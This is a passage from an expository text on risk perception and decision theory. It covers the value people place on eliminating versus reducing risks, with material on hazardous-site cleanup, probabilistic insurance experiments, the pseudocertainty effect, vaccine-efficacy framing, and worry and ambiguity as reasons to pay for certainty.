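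In the study's 1995 summary volume, Schulze and colleagues estimated that participants valued a cap with a groundwater barrier at 70 to 90 per cent of what they would pay for complete cleanup. In the landfill versions of the survey, this option cost 24 or 32 per cent as much as complete cleanup. Studies of house prices had found losses of more than $10,000 on homes within about a mile of a listed site. Schulze and colleagues used these losses to estimate the total benefit of partial cleanup at $15 billion to $89 billion for the 1,157 nonfederal sites. But the benefits of going beyond what was needed to end immediate and unacceptable risks exceeded the costs at only 13 to 39 per cent of the sites, mainly those with many people living nearby.

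This calculation counts residents' fears as real losses, whether or not experts share them, because frightened buyers lower the price of a house. Hamilton and Viscusi counted expected cancers instead, so the two approaches can disagree about a particular site. Schulze and colleagues argued that in a democracy the public's values should decide how far a cleanup goes, with experts supplying information about risks and costs. Informed residents don't always ask for more digging. At the Smuggler Mine near Aspen, Colorado, they supported a referendum against complete cleanup because removing the waste would probably have exposed them to greater risks than containing it.

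## Insurance that might not pay

A policy that always pays its claims removes a financial risk, while one that sometimes fails to pay only reduces it. The difference in what people would pay for the two is a certainty premium, without the complications of a polluter or a poison. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 Stanford students to imagine that full insurance against fire or theft was barely worth its price, and then described a cheaper policy called probabilistic insurance. The customer would pay half the premium in advance. If damage occurred on an odd day of the month, the customer would pay the other half and the company would cover the whole loss. If it occurred on an even day, the company would refund the half premium and the customer would bear the loss. Only 20 per cent said they would buy it.

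Expected utility theory implies that a cautious person should want the odd-day policy, even though turning it down looks like ordinary caution. Someone who finds full insurance barely worth its price, y, is indifferent between buying it and going without. By the independence axiom, they are equally content to let a coin toss decide whether they buy it. If damage occurs, the odd-day policy gives the same results as the coin toss. Half the time the customer pays y and has full cover, and half the time they pay nothing and bear the loss. If no damage occurs, the coin toss costs them either y or nothing, while the odd-day policy costs y/2 for certain. Anyone who dislikes risk prefers the certain y/2, so they should prefer the odd-day policy to the coin toss, and therefore to both full insurance and no insurance.

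In symbols, let p be the probability of damage and w the person's wealth. Give the uninsured loss a utility of 0 and undamaged wealth a utility of 1. Indifference then means that u(w − y) = 1 − p. The odd-day policy has an expected utility of

½p·(1 − p) + ½p·0 + (1 − p)·u(w − y/2),

which is greater than 1 − p if u(w − y/2) is greater than 1 − p/2. For a risk-averse person it must be, because 1 − p/2 is the average of u(w) and u(w − y), and such a person values the midpoint between two sums above the average of their utilities.

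### A 1 per cent chance of non-payment

Customers can't count on a refund from an insurer that goes bankrupt or cheats them. Wakker, Thaler and Tversky therefore dropped the refund in *Probabilistic Insurance* (1997) and cut the chance of non-payment to 1 per cent. They asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a house that would cost $125,000 to replace and had a 1 in 200 chance of catching fire each year. The students said what they would pay for full insurance, and then for a policy under which the company would draw a two-digit number at random after a fire and refuse the claim if it matched the last two digits of the customer's social security number. Two other groups saw a price for a reliable policy and said how much less they would pay for one with a 1 per cent chance of non-payment.

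| Respondents | Policy | Reliable | 1% chance of non-payment | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 students | Fire, $125,000 house | $700 | $500 | 29% |
| The same students | Fire, $250,000 house | $1,300 | $900 | 31% |
| 144 students | Car | $100 | $70 | 30% |
| 75 money managers | International investment | $1,000 | $750 | 25% |

Under expected utility, the premium cut should be about 1 per cent. Someone who is indifferent between paying $700 for full insurance and going without is also indifferent to a draw that sells them full insurance 99 times in 100 and otherwise leaves them uninsured with their $700. On average, they pay $693. At that price, the policy that might not pay is almost as good as the draw. Its one real drawback is that a customer whose claim fails has also lost the premium, which has a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening each year.

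Wakker and colleagues calculated that someone with about $603,000 and logarithmic utility would pay $700 for the reliable policy and $692.9952 for the one that might not pay. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. The researchers tried 20 utility functions in all, including some under which an extra dollar was worth 1,000 times as much after the loss as before it. The price of the unreliable policy never fell below 98.6 per cent of the reliable policy's. By their formula, a price of $500 would make sense only if a dollar were worth at least 5,500 times as much to someone whose uninsured house had burned down as to someone who had lost nothing.

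The chance of getting nothing seems to have bothered people more than the smaller average payout. In another survey, 57 MBA students in Chicago priced two policies with the same average payout. One would pay 99 per cent of every claim, and the other had a 99 per cent chance of paying in full. The median student valued the first at 95 per cent of the price of full insurance and the second at 50 per cent.

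### Weighing a 1 in 20,000 chance

Decision weights can account for a cut of this size. The catch leaves the customer with a 1 in 20,000 chance of an unpaid fire, and people may give that chance far more weight than it deserves. Wakker and colleagues used a curve proposed by Drazen Prelec, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.65), which gives a weight of about 0.052 to a 1 in 200 chance and about 0.012 to a 1 in 20,000 chance. The policy with the catch therefore removes 99 per cent of the probability of an unpaid fire but only 77 per cent of its weight, so it should be worth about 77 per cent of $700, or $541, which is close to the students' $500.

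However, this result depends on the curve and on whether people combine the probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's formula, with their parameter for losses, implies a cut of only 4 per cent, to about $670. Prelec's curve gives a cut of only 7 per cent if people weigh the 1 per cent chance of refusal separately from the chance of fire. All of these probabilities are far below the 5 per cent at which Tversky and Kahneman stopped trusting the fit of their formula.

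Prelec's curve also overprices ordinary insurance. If the fire has a weight of 0.052 and people value money in proportion to its amount, as Wakker and colleagues assumed in this calculation, full insurance on a $125,000 house should be worth about $6,500, but the students offered $700.

Jaspersen, Peter and Ragin (2022), in *Probability weighting and insurance demand in a unified framework*, show that this problem is general. Overweighting small probabilities gives more weight to the chance of an unpaid claim, but also to the chance of the original loss, which raises demand for any insurance. When buyers choose how much of a loss to cover, the second effect is usually larger. Using preferences estimated from laboratory choices, they considered insurance against a 1 per cent risk, priced at 10 per cent above its average cost. On average, decision weights predicted more demand than expected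 utility did as long as the insurer paid at least 5 per cent of valid claims. Decision weights may therefore explain why people value an unreliable policy so much less than a reliable one, but not why they buy less of the unreliable policy than expected utility predicts.

### Insuring an €800 coin collection

The prices in these surveys were hypothetical. Zimmer, Gründl and colleagues (2014), in *An incentive-compatible experiment on probabilistic insurance*, tested the idea with real money. They told 181 people in Germany to imagine inheriting a coin collection worth €800, with a 5 per cent risk of theft. One participant, chosen by lot, would really receive the €800, and a ball from a bingo cage would decide whether it was stolen. Participants stated the most they would pay for each of four policies, with chances of non-payment from zero to 3 per cent. The researchers had already sealed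 a price for each policy in an envelope. Anyone who had offered at least that much would get the policy at the sealed price, so participants had no reason to misstate their maximum.

Thirteen people wanted no insurance. The table gives the offers of the other 168 and the medians that Prelec's curve predicts from the €54 they offered for the reliable policy.

| Chance of non-payment | Average payout | Mean offer | Median offer | Median predicted by Prelec's curve |
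|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €40.00 | €92 | €54 | – |
| 1% | €39.60 | €69 | €49 | €44 |
| 2% | €39.20 | €57 | €40 | €42 |
| 3% | €38.80 | €46 | €29 | €40 |

Offers fell much faster than expected utility allows, so the dislike of unreliable insurance isn't limited to hypothetical questions. The evidence for a special attraction to zero risk is weaker. The mean offer fell by €23 at the first step, then by €12 and €11, as a certainty premium would imply. The median showed the opposite pattern, falling by €5, then €9, then €11. The steep first drop in the mean came largely from people who had offered a lot for the reliable policy. Only 6 of the 168 participants insisted on a policy with no risk of non-payment, while 129 offered something for all four policies.

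All four policies appeared on one screen, which probably encouraged people to spread out their prices. Each participant also had only a 1 in 181 chance of owning the collection, which may have weakened any certainty effect.

Zimmer and colleagues then used the offers to model an insurer with no competitors. Its best price for a policy with no default risk was €131, at which 40 of the 181 people would buy. With a 1 per cent risk, the best price fell to €110 and the number of buyers to 36. The safer company was worth 42 per cent more to its shareholders, and zero risk remained the best choice when they limited prices to the average cost of claims. They concluded that an insurer should aim for no default risk at all.

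No real insurer can eliminate its risk of default, and even the model's "default-free" company had a 0.07 per cent chance of failing. Zimmer and colleagues argue that customers treat a company this safe as riskless, but their experiment can't confirm this because it included no risks between zero and 1 per cent. The advice to aim for zero risk also assumes that customers know how likely an insurer is to fail, since a company gains much less from being safe if they don't. Zimmer and colleagues therefore favour making insurers disclose the risk.

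### Reading a stated risk as a warning

Ordinary insurance policies don't state how often claims go unpaid, so a customer who reads that 1 claim in 100 will go unpaid may reasonably conclude that the company is worse than its rivals, or that the true rate is higher.

But the suspicion would have to be very strong to explain the 1997 answers. Under expected utility, paying $500 instead of $700 makes sense for someone who expects the insurer to refuse about 29 per cent of claims. People overestimate the risk of default, but usually by less than that. In a preliminary study, Zimmer and colleagues showed people the wording of a credit rating that corresponds to a 0.3 per cent chance of default in a year. The median guess was 1 per cent, although a few very high guesses pushed the average to 8 per cent.

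Strangeness may have lowered the students' offers for fire insurance as much as suspicion did. No insurer settles claims by matching social security numbers, and in the gift card experiments described earlier, having to open a locked box cut offers by about a third even though it carried no risk. The offers for fire insurance fell by a similar proportion. The survey would have needed a version in which the company drew a number but paid the claim regardless to separate the two effects. In the coin experiment, where a bingo cage replaced the insurer's decision and people were told how it worked, the median offer fell by 9 per cent at the first step, compared with 29 per cent for the fire insurance. This is consistent with suspicion or strangeness having inflated the insurance figure, but the experiments also differed in their stakes and in the risk of loss.

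Outside the laboratory, customers rarely know the chance that an insurer will refuse to pay. Biener, Landmann and Santana studied this ambiguity with 816 people in 42 Philippine villages in *Contract Nonperformance Risk and Uncertainty in Insurance Markets*. Each player started a round with 210 pesos, close to a day's minimum farm wage, and had a 30 per cent chance of losing 150. Some could pay 60 pesos for insurance that always paid out. Others could pay 50 pesos for insurance with a 10 per cent chance of non-payment, decided by drawing a ball from a bag. One group knew how many of the ten balls meant refusal, but another did not, because the researchers had filled the bag blind from a larger one in which 1 ball in 10 meant refusal.

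About 88 per cent of players bought insurance when it was reliable, 71 per cent when it had a known risk of not paying and 56 per cent when that risk was unknown. The fall from 88 to 71 per cent is well established, and it happened even though the unreliable policy was cheaper relative to its average payout. The further fall to 56 per cent is less certain (p = 0.062). Players who did not know what was in the bag guessed on average that about 2.5 of the 10 balls meant refusal, and their guesses did not improve over six rounds. Hearing about other players' claims seemed to have no effect on them.

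Biener and colleagues point out that pessimism and a dislike of ambiguity (unknown odds) would lead to the same choices, so purchases alone can't show which was responsible. Peter and Ying's *Do you trust your insurer?* (2020) models a buyer who dislikes both risk and ambiguity. In the model, buyers who dislike ambiguity more choose less cover, but a more pessimistic view of the insurer can raise or lower the amount.

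In another version of the game, the instructions said that claims might go unpaid because the insurer didn't want to pay, with fraud as an example, rather than because the policy didn't cover that type of loss. With a known 10 per cent risk, purchases fell from 71 to 59 per cent, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. If it is real, people care about why a claim fails as well as how often, and it is reasonable to care about a company's bad faith.

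### When the premium makes a bad outcome worse

Even a buyer who trusts the stated odds can have a good reason to refuse. This would be true in the Philippine game if the 210 pesos were all the money a player had. An uninsured player who suffers the loss keeps 60 pesos, but an insured player whose claim fails keeps only 10, having also paid the premium. With logarithmic utility, the player should buy the unreliable policy if 1 claim in 10 fails but refuse it if 1 in 4 does, which is roughly what players who didn't know the odds believed. A more cautious player, whose utility is −1 divided by wealth, should buy the reliable policy at 60 pesos and refuse the unreliable one at 50, even knowing that only 1 claim in 10 fails. The villagers had other money, so the game could not ruin them, but a family deciding whether to insure its only harvest may be in much the same position as the imaginary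 player.

This matters most for index insurance, which pays farmers according to a measurement such as local rainfall instead of the damage to their own fields. *Managing Basis Risk with Multi-scale Index Insurance* calls the mismatch between the index and the damage basis risk. A farmer can lose a crop in a season when the rain gauge records enough rain, and so receive no payout after paying the premium. Daniel Clarke argued in 2016 that, under expected utility, demand for such insurance can rise and then fall as people become more risk-averse, so the most risk-averse may sensibly buy the least.

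Some of the reluctance also comes from the two uncertain steps in index insurance, whether the crop fails and whether the index records the failure. Many people dislike a two-stage risk more than a single risk with the same overall odds. *Managing Basis Risk with Multi-scale Index Insurance* used field experiments with cotton farmers in Mali to simulate their demand for index insurance, and estimated that this dislike alone lowers it by about 13 percentage points. Baylis, Naeem and Zappalà (2025), in *Demand for Crop Insurance*, list basis risk, poor information, a shortage of cash and limited trust as reasons demand can be low, and note that few farmers buy crop insurance even in rich countries.

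Coffee farmers in Guatemala who played insurance games responded much like the Chicago MBA students. *Utility, Risk, and Demand for Incomplete Insurance* found that demand for rainfall insurance was strong when severe losses were larger than the payout, but weaker when a shock might bring no payout. An insurer that can't afford to cover every loss in full may therefore attract more customers by paying part of every claim than by paying most claims completely and refusing the rest.

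## Risks that are eliminated only on a condition

People value an insurance policy much less if it has a stated chance of not paying, even though every policy leaves some losses uncovered. A policy that covers fire but not flood, for example, leaves the homeowner with some chance of an uninsured loss. An agent could truthfully describe it as complete protection against fire or as a partial reduction in the chance of losing the house. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman predicted that people would like the same policy better when an agent described it as complete protection. They called this pattern the pseudocertainty effect, in which people treat an outcome as certain when it is certain only if some condition holds.

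### A sure win in the second stage

Tversky and Kahneman put three questions about money to three groups of about 80 students each. One student in ten, selected in advance, played for real money.

One group chose between a sure $30 and an 80 per cent chance of $45. A second group considered a two-stage game. Players had a 75 per cent chance of leaving the first stage with nothing and a 25 per cent chance of reaching the second, which offered either a sure $30 or an 80 per cent chance of $45. They had to choose between these two options before the game began. A third group chose directly between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45.

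| Question | Chose the $30 option | Chose the $45 option |
|---|---|---|
| Direct choice: $30 for certain, or $45 with a chance of 80% | 78% | 22% |
| Two-stage game: the same choice, reached one time in four | 74% | 26% |
| One-stage choice: $30 with a chance of 25%, or $45 with a chance of 20% | 42% | 58% |

At the start of the game, a player who picks the "sure" $30 has a 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 chance of getting it, and a player who picks the gamble has a 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 chance of $45. The one-stage choice offers the same chances, so anyone who cares only about prizes and their probabilities should answer both questions the same way. But 74 per cent took the $30 in the two-stage game, compared with 42 per cent in the one-stage choice.

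The difference between the direct choice and the one-stage choice is the certainty effect, also seen in Allais's choices. The difference between the game and the one-stage choice is called the pseudocertainty effect because no outcome in the game was certain.

Random error is a weaker explanation here than it was for the certainty effect, because the game and the one-stage choice have identical odds. Tversky and Kahneman also asked another 205 people all three questions, without payment. Of these, 83 took the $30 in the game and the $45 gamble in the one-stage choice, while 21 did the reverse. If people had been equally careless in both questions, the two numbers should have been about the same. However, about half of the group, 101 people, chose the same option both times.

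### Why people judge only the last stage

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people set aside whatever is common to both options. The 75 per cent chance of leaving with nothing is the same whichever prize a player picks, so players ignore it and compare a sure thing with a gamble. Tversky and Kahneman expected people to do this when some event would give every option the same outcome and the question states the remaining probabilities on the assumption that this event does not happen. In the one-stage choice, the 25 and 20 per cent chances already include the first stage, so there is nothing to set aside.

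Decision weights can explain the choices in the two-stage game only if players simplified the problem before weighing it. With the median figures that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, $30 is worth about 70 per cent as much as $45. An 80 per cent chance gets a weight of 0.61, so the formula predicts that people will take the sure $30 in the direct choice. A 20 per cent chance gets about 90 per cent of the weight of a 25 per cent chance, so the formula predicts the $45 in the one-stage choice. The majority chose as predicted in both cases. Applied to the two-stage game's overall odds, the formula also predicts the $45, but only 26 per cent of players chose it.

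Ignoring what the options have in common is not foolish in itself. Independence requires it, and someone who always did it would give the same answer to all three questions. The students ignored the common part when the question separated it for them, but not when they would have had to find it themselves. Tversky and Kahneman regarded this as worse than the certainty effect. A person can defend Allais's choices by rejecting the independence axiom, but it is harder to defend preferring $30 under one description and a chance at $45 under another when the odds are identical.

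They also thought it was not obvious which of the two answers people should give up. One argument for choosing the $30 from the start is that it avoids regret. Suppose a player prefers the sure $30 in the direct choice and the $45 in the one-stage choice, and works out that the game has the same odds as the one-stage choice. If the player therefore picks the gamble and reaches the second stage, they will wish they had picked the sure sum, much like the roulette victim who pays to lock a wallet and then pays to unlock it.

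The same simplification can lead people to choose the option with more expected deaths. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, an epidemic threatened lives only if a particular virus carried it, which had a 10 per cent chance. If it did, one programme would mean a sure loss of 75 lives and the other an 80 per cent chance of losing 100. Respondents answered as if the virus were certainly present, and most people in that position prefer the gamble to the sure loss. Overall, the choice was between a 10 per cent chance of losing 75 lives and an 8 per cent chance of losing 100. Most people who saw it stated that way preferred the first, which has the lower expected toll, 7.5 deaths against 8.

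### One strain of two, or half of one disease

Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein tested the idea in a study they first published in 1982 and described again in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (1985). They asked college students whether they would volunteer for a vaccine. Half read about a disease expected to strike 20 per cent of the population and a vaccine that protected half the people who received it. The others read about a disease with two equally likely strains, each expected to strike 10 per cent of the population, and nobody could get both. Their vaccine gave complete protection against one strain and none against the other.

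In a population of 1,000, the disease makes 200 people ill if nobody is vaccinated. If everyone is vaccinated, the half-effective vaccine prevents half of those cases, while the strain vaccine prevents all 100 cases of one strain and none of the other 100. Either way, 100 people fall ill and each person's risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent. Yet 57 per cent of students said they would get the strain vaccine, compared with 40 per cent for the half-effective one.

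Under the 1992 formula for losses, a fall in risk from 20 to 10 per cent lowers the decision weight by 0.087. A student who looks only at the covered strain sees a fall from 10 per cent to zero, which lowers the weight by 0.170, so the reduction could feel nearly twice as large.

Students might have had sensible reasons to prefer the strain vaccine. Another vaccine could later cover the other strain, while a second dose of the half-effective one might not help people who had not responded to the first. "Protects half" may also have made the vaccine seem poorly made. Neither version mentioned a second vaccine or the quality of the one offered, so students who reasoned this way were relying on their own assumptions.

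The study doesn't show which group was closer to the right answer. Halving a one-in-five chance of illness may well be worth an injection, in which case 40 per cent acceptance was too low. Tversky and Kahneman likewise noted that, with protective measures in general, people may overvalue eliminating a risk or undervalue reducing one.

### The appeal of "100%"

People may be drawn partly to the figure of 100 per cent itself. In *100% of anything looks good*, Meng Li asked 470 people about vaccines against viruses that cause cancer. They preferred a vaccine that was 100 per cent effective against the viruses behind 70 per cent of cases to one that was 70 per cent effective against the viruses behind all cases, although both prevent 70 per cent of cases.

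In an experiment with 129 people, Li added vaccines that prevented the same share of cases but had no 100 per cent in their description. People liked both of the original vaccines better than these. Ignoring what the options have in common would not produce that result, because someone who looked only at how well a vaccine works against the viruses it covers should prefer one that is 95 per cent effective against 74 per cent of them to one that is 70 per cent effective against all of them. In a third experiment, people preferred a free cup of coffee every ten days to smaller discounts that came more often, but the preference vanished when the savings came as points instead of percentages. Li's explanation is that 100 per cent serves as a landmark, especially on scales that stop there, as probabilities and discounts do but points do not.

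In three studies with 947 participants in all, Silverstein, Bjälkebring and colleagues (2019), in *Numeracy, Pseudocertainty, and the 100% Effect*, found the pseudocertainty effect but no evidence that "100%" had a separate appeal. The evidence that people prefer complete protection against part of a threat is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are drawn to "100%" in general.

### Vaccine figures in the pandemic

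COVID-19 gave researchers a real example of the problem, because the same vaccine had a different efficacy figure for each outcome. The Johnson & Johnson vaccine was 66 per cent effective against symptomatic illness, 85 per cent against severe illness and close to 100 per cent against hospitalization and death. News reports led with different figures.

Kreps and Kriner (2022), in *Communication about vaccine efficacy and COVID-19 vaccine choice*, asked 1,194 American adults to choose a one-dose vaccine modelled on Johnson & Johnson's, a two-dose vaccine modelled on Pfizer's, or neither. Each respondent saw one set of figures or none. The table gives the two-dose vaccine's lead in percentage points, with a minus sign where the one-dose vaccine was ahead.

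| Efficacy figures shown | One dose | Two doses | Lead, all respondents | Lead, unvaccinated respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 12 | −13 |
| Against symptomatic illness | 66% | 91% | 55 | 22 |
| Against severe illness | 85% | 95% | 43 | 30 |
| Against hospitalization and death | Over 95% | Over 95% | 7 | −24 |
| All three | As above | As above | 43 | 22 |

When respondents saw only the figures for hospitalization and death, the gap almost disappeared, and unvaccinated people favoured the single dose by a wide margin. When respondents saw all three figures, the two-dose vaccine regained its lead. The narrow category made a vaccine that often failed to prevent illness look as good as one that rarely failed. Seeing all three figures does not seem to have discouraged unvaccinated people, since 42 per cent of those who did would have taken one of the vaccines, compared with 40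 per cent of those who saw only the hospitalization figure.

Because each group had different facts, this is not a clean test of framing. Cesareo, Tagliabue and colleagues (2023), in *Framing Effects on Willingness and Perceptions towards COVID-19 Vaccination among University Students*, came closer by showing everyone the same facts. Italian students saw two vaccines that both cut the chance of hospitalization by 100 per cent. One cut the chance of infection by 94 per cent and the other by 66 per cent. For some students the 100 per cent appeared in large type inside a drawing of a syringe, with the infection figures in small type below, and for the others the positions were reversed. Students who saw the 100 per cent in large type were about 0.9 points more willing to be vaccinated on a ten-point scale. The study had only 109 students, nearly all women, and the confidence interval just includes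 zero, so the result is suggestive at best.

Neither study described the same level of protection in two ways, as the strain question did. Both also involved harms of different severity. The two strains in the 1982 study caused the same illness, so people had no reason to care which one the vaccine stopped. But hospitalization is much worse than a few days of fever, so a person may reasonably care most about the figure for hospitalization.

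Sounding certain can also backfire when people later read conflicting information. In the trial described in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, participants who read a certain-sounding announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine were no more willing to be vaccinated than those who read one that mentioned uncertainty. After participants read conflicting information, willingness fell further among those who had read the certain announcement.

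### Multiplying the stages out

Almost any partial measure can be described as elimination if someone defines the category narrowly enough. In the health officer's choice, programme A lowers the risk of one illness from 5 to 2 in 1,000, and programme B removes a 2 in 1,000 risk of another, equally serious illness. Suppose that a single strain causes three in every five cases of the first illness and that A works by wiping out that strain. The officer could then truthfully say that A eliminates a strain, and with it a risk of 3 in 1,000, which is larger than the risk B eliminates. If the two illnesses are counted together, both programmes only reduce the total risk, A from 7 to 4 in 1,000 and B from 7 to 5.

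The half-effective vaccine completely protects the half of recipients in whom it works. It sounds weaker than the strain vaccine only because nobody can identify those people in advance. Similarly, completely cleaning up one of two landfills eliminates a risk only if each landfill counts as a separate risk.

A reader can test any claim of complete protection by starting from the whole risk of the harm they care about and multiplying:

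risk removed = baseline risk × share of that risk the measure covers × effectiveness within that share

The strain vaccine reduces risk by 0.20 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.10, and the half-effective vaccine reduces it by 0.20 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.10. Harms that differ in severity need separate calculations. Suppose that 100 in 1,000 unvaccinated people would develop symptoms of COVID-19 and 5 would go to hospital. With the efficacy figures that Kreps and Kriner used, 34 of 1,000 vaccinated people would develop symptoms after the one-dose vaccine and 9 after the two-dose vaccine, and fewer than one would go to hospital after either.

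The share of the risk covered is usually the hardest number to find, and advertisers have little reason to supply it, but even a range is useful. If the covered strain might cause between 30 and 70 per cent of cases, the strain vaccine removes between 6 and 14 percentage points of the 20 per cent risk. It may therefore do better or worse than the half-effective vaccine, which removes 10.

When Silverstein and colleagues told participants the overall effectiveness of each vaccine, so that they didn't have to do the multiplication themselves, the pseudocertainty effect shrank among those who were better with numbers. A pictograph of the overall effectiveness reduced the effect regardless of people's skill with numbers.

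## Whether worry and doubt justify paying for certainty

People find complete protection less attractive when they see clear figures for overall risk, so part of its appeal comes from misreading the risk. The rest may be better justified. People who pay extra to reach zero can say that they are buying peace of mind, protection against a wrong estimate, freedom from having to keep watch, or certainty for its own sake. Each defence implies something about who should pay extra for certainty and how much, and some of these implications can be checked against existing experiments.

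### Worry as a fixed cost

Suppose that someone worries for as long as any risk of a harm remains, and that the worry costs them the same amount, k, whether the risk is large or small. If they value each unit of risk at v, lowering the risk from p to q is worth

v × (p − q) if q is above zero, and v × p + k if q is zero.

Someone who values each 1-in-1,000 reduction in risk at $10 and peace of mind at $25 would pay $10 to go from 3 in 1,000 to 2, another $10 to go from 2 to 1, and $35 to go from 1 to zero. Expected utility theory allows this. Under the independence axiom, people should ignore whatever two options have in common, but only the option that leaves some risk also leaves people worried, including the large majority who never come to harm.

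If people pay a premium to eliminate a risk because doing so ends their worry, the premium should be the same whether the final reduction to zero is large or small. There should be no premium when a similar risk remains, because people would go on worrying, or when they are not exposed to the risk themselves.

Some evidence does fit a fixed cost of worry. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Cass Sunstein and Richard Zeckhauser describe an experiment in which the median person would pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of an electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. If the price is a fixed sum plus an amount for each percentage point, the fixed sum is about $6.97 and each point adds about 3 cents. Cutting the chance from 99 to 1 per cent would then be worth $3, and removing the last point would be worth $7. Probability mattered much more when the threat was a $20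 penalty, and people would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99 per cent chance of it as a 1 per cent chance. The two shock prices can't establish that the cost is fixed, though, because a curve that climbs steeply near zero and then flattens would fit them equally well.

Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, found similar insensitivity in an insurance experiment with large sums at stake. When people did not know the exact probability of a loss, making that probability 1,000 times larger had almost no effect on what they would pay. Worry had a much larger effect than their own estimates of the probability. But many people would pay nothing. An earlier experiment, *Low-probability insurance decisions* (Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas, 2002), found that people who paid nothing and people who paid far too much differed in how concerned they were,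 not in how likely they thought the loss was. So if there is a fixed cost, it is large for some people and close to zero for many others.

A worried person's willingness to pay for protection may not be stable. *Worry and the illusion of safety* reports an experiment with real objects in which people prone to worry generally paid more for protection. When the researchers gave participants the objects, only the worriers cut their offers significantly.

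Worry can also depend on probability. In *Determinants of Priority for Risk Reduction*, Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2000) questioned 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 other people. How much they wanted action on a risk depended largely on how much they worried about it, and their worry depended largely on how likely they thought the harm was. If worry falls as the risk falls, every reduction brings some relief, not just the one that eliminates the risk.

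*Patient perspectives on patient similarity-based risk communication for uncontrolled type 2 diabetes* (Ong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people in Singapore who had poorly controlled diabetes. A doctor showed each of them how often complications had affected similar patients. Several wanted no risk at all. One accepted that 3 per cent was very low but said, "I still prefer zero percent." Another said that even a slight risk would be worrying, which suggests that any risk causes a fixed amount of worry, but also that higher percentages were more alarming, which suggests that worry grows with the risk. Nobody had to give anything up for zero, and anyone would prefer 0 to 3 per cent if nothing else changed. The patient who preferred zero to 3 per cent also expected the risk to rise with age, and so may have thought the true risk was higher than 3 per cent.

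Prices are a better test, and they don't agree. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 Americans, asked some people to price an injection that removed a 1 in 1,000 risk from a rare and fatal virus, and others to price one that cut the risk from 4 to 3 in 1,000. On a scale where 2 meant $100 and 3 meant $1,000, the average answers were 3.27 and 2.20, and repeating the survey gave almost the same result. However, as printed, only the question about removing the whole risk mentions a low-interest loan, which could have raised the offers.

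In the Swedish survey described earlier, people offered smaller risk reductions were willing to pay less in total. If the premium for certainty were a fixed sum for relief from worry, it should have made up a larger percentage of their price. It made up a smaller percentage for all five causes of death. These differences could be due to chance, but they don't support a fixed sum.

Answers to another question in *Twin-2K-500* also go against the model. People who read that a $500 seatbelt would save the 500 drivers who die each year in one type of collision were less inclined to order it than people who read that it would save 98 per cent of them (4.44 against 4.75 on a five-point scale). Yet the belt that saved everyone would have left its buyer with one less danger to worry about. People seem to have used the percentage to judge how good the belt was, and those who saw only the number 500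 had nothing to compare it with.

The prediction about similar risks did no better with the insecticide shoppers, who offered about as much to eliminate two injuries separately as to eliminate both at once. A defender can answer that people worry about each hazard separately. But then the amount of worry depends on how the hazards are grouped, and an agency could reduce it by listing two hazards under one name without making anyone safer.

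Worry may also affect the decision itself. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) emphasises the emotions people feel at the moment of choosing. Someone frightened at that moment may pay more for relief than it turns out to be worth, in which case k measures a distortion of judgement as well as a benefit.

### When the stated risk may be wrong

A residual risk of 1 in 10,000 is an estimate. If the estimate may be wrong, and removing the source would end the danger whatever its true size, it can make sense to pay more for removal, depending on what kind of mistake is likely.

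Suppose drinking from a well carries a stated risk of 2 in 10,000 a year. A filter would halve the risk, and a new water supply would end it. The table gives the expected risk per 10,000 people after allowing for different mistakes.

| Possible mistake | Well | Well with filter | New supply | Gain from filter | Further gain from new supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% chance that the contaminant is 20 times as dangerous as stated | 5.8 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
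| 10% chance that the filter does nothing | 2 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 10% chance of a second contaminant that adds 20 in 10,000 and passes through the filter | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Thinking that the contaminant is more dangerous than stated raises the value of both steps equally, so it doesn't justify paying more for the last one. Paying more makes sense when the filter would leave a doubt that the new supply would remove. In the bottom row, the last step is worth three times as much as the first, even to someone who cares only about expected harm.

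The estimate of zero risk may be wrong too. If the new supply also has a 10 per cent chance of carrying an unnoticed contaminant that adds a risk of 20 in 10,000, its expected risk is 2 in 10,000. The last step in the bottom row is then worth 1, and the premium disappears.

A zero risk found by testing is also an estimate. A product that harms nobody in 300 trials could still have a true risk of 1 per cent, because a product that risky would cause no harm in 300 trials about 5 per cent of the time. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 harmless trials. A buyer may therefore be safer with a stated risk of 1 in 10,000 based on millions of cases than with a zero based on 300 trials.

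Many people dislike not knowing a probability, even when it doesn't change the expected harm. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather draw from the urn with known proportions. In *Risk, ambiguity, and insurance*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989) found the same dislike when economically sophisticated people, including professional actuaries, priced insurance against unlikely losses, though it weakened as the losses became more likely. Doubt about a probability may therefore matter most when little risk remains.

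People will pay to reduce such doubt even if the risk doesn't reach zero. Wohl (1994), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Consumers' Willingness to Pay for Pesticide-Residue Certification*, surveyed people in Michigan by telephone and estimated that they would pay 32 per cent more for apples certified to meet standards for pesticide residues. One of the certificates promised only that the apples met federal standards. The amount people would pay varied with how unsure they were about the risk. An earlier study had found that people who thought the residues very risky would pay about the same as people who thought them only slightly risky. Doubt is thus a reason to pay for better information. Removing a hazard is another way to end doubt, but it is often expensive.

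Ambiguity can't explain the premium on certainty in experiments that give people the exact odds, such as Allais's questions and the coin insurance, unless people disbelieve those odds.

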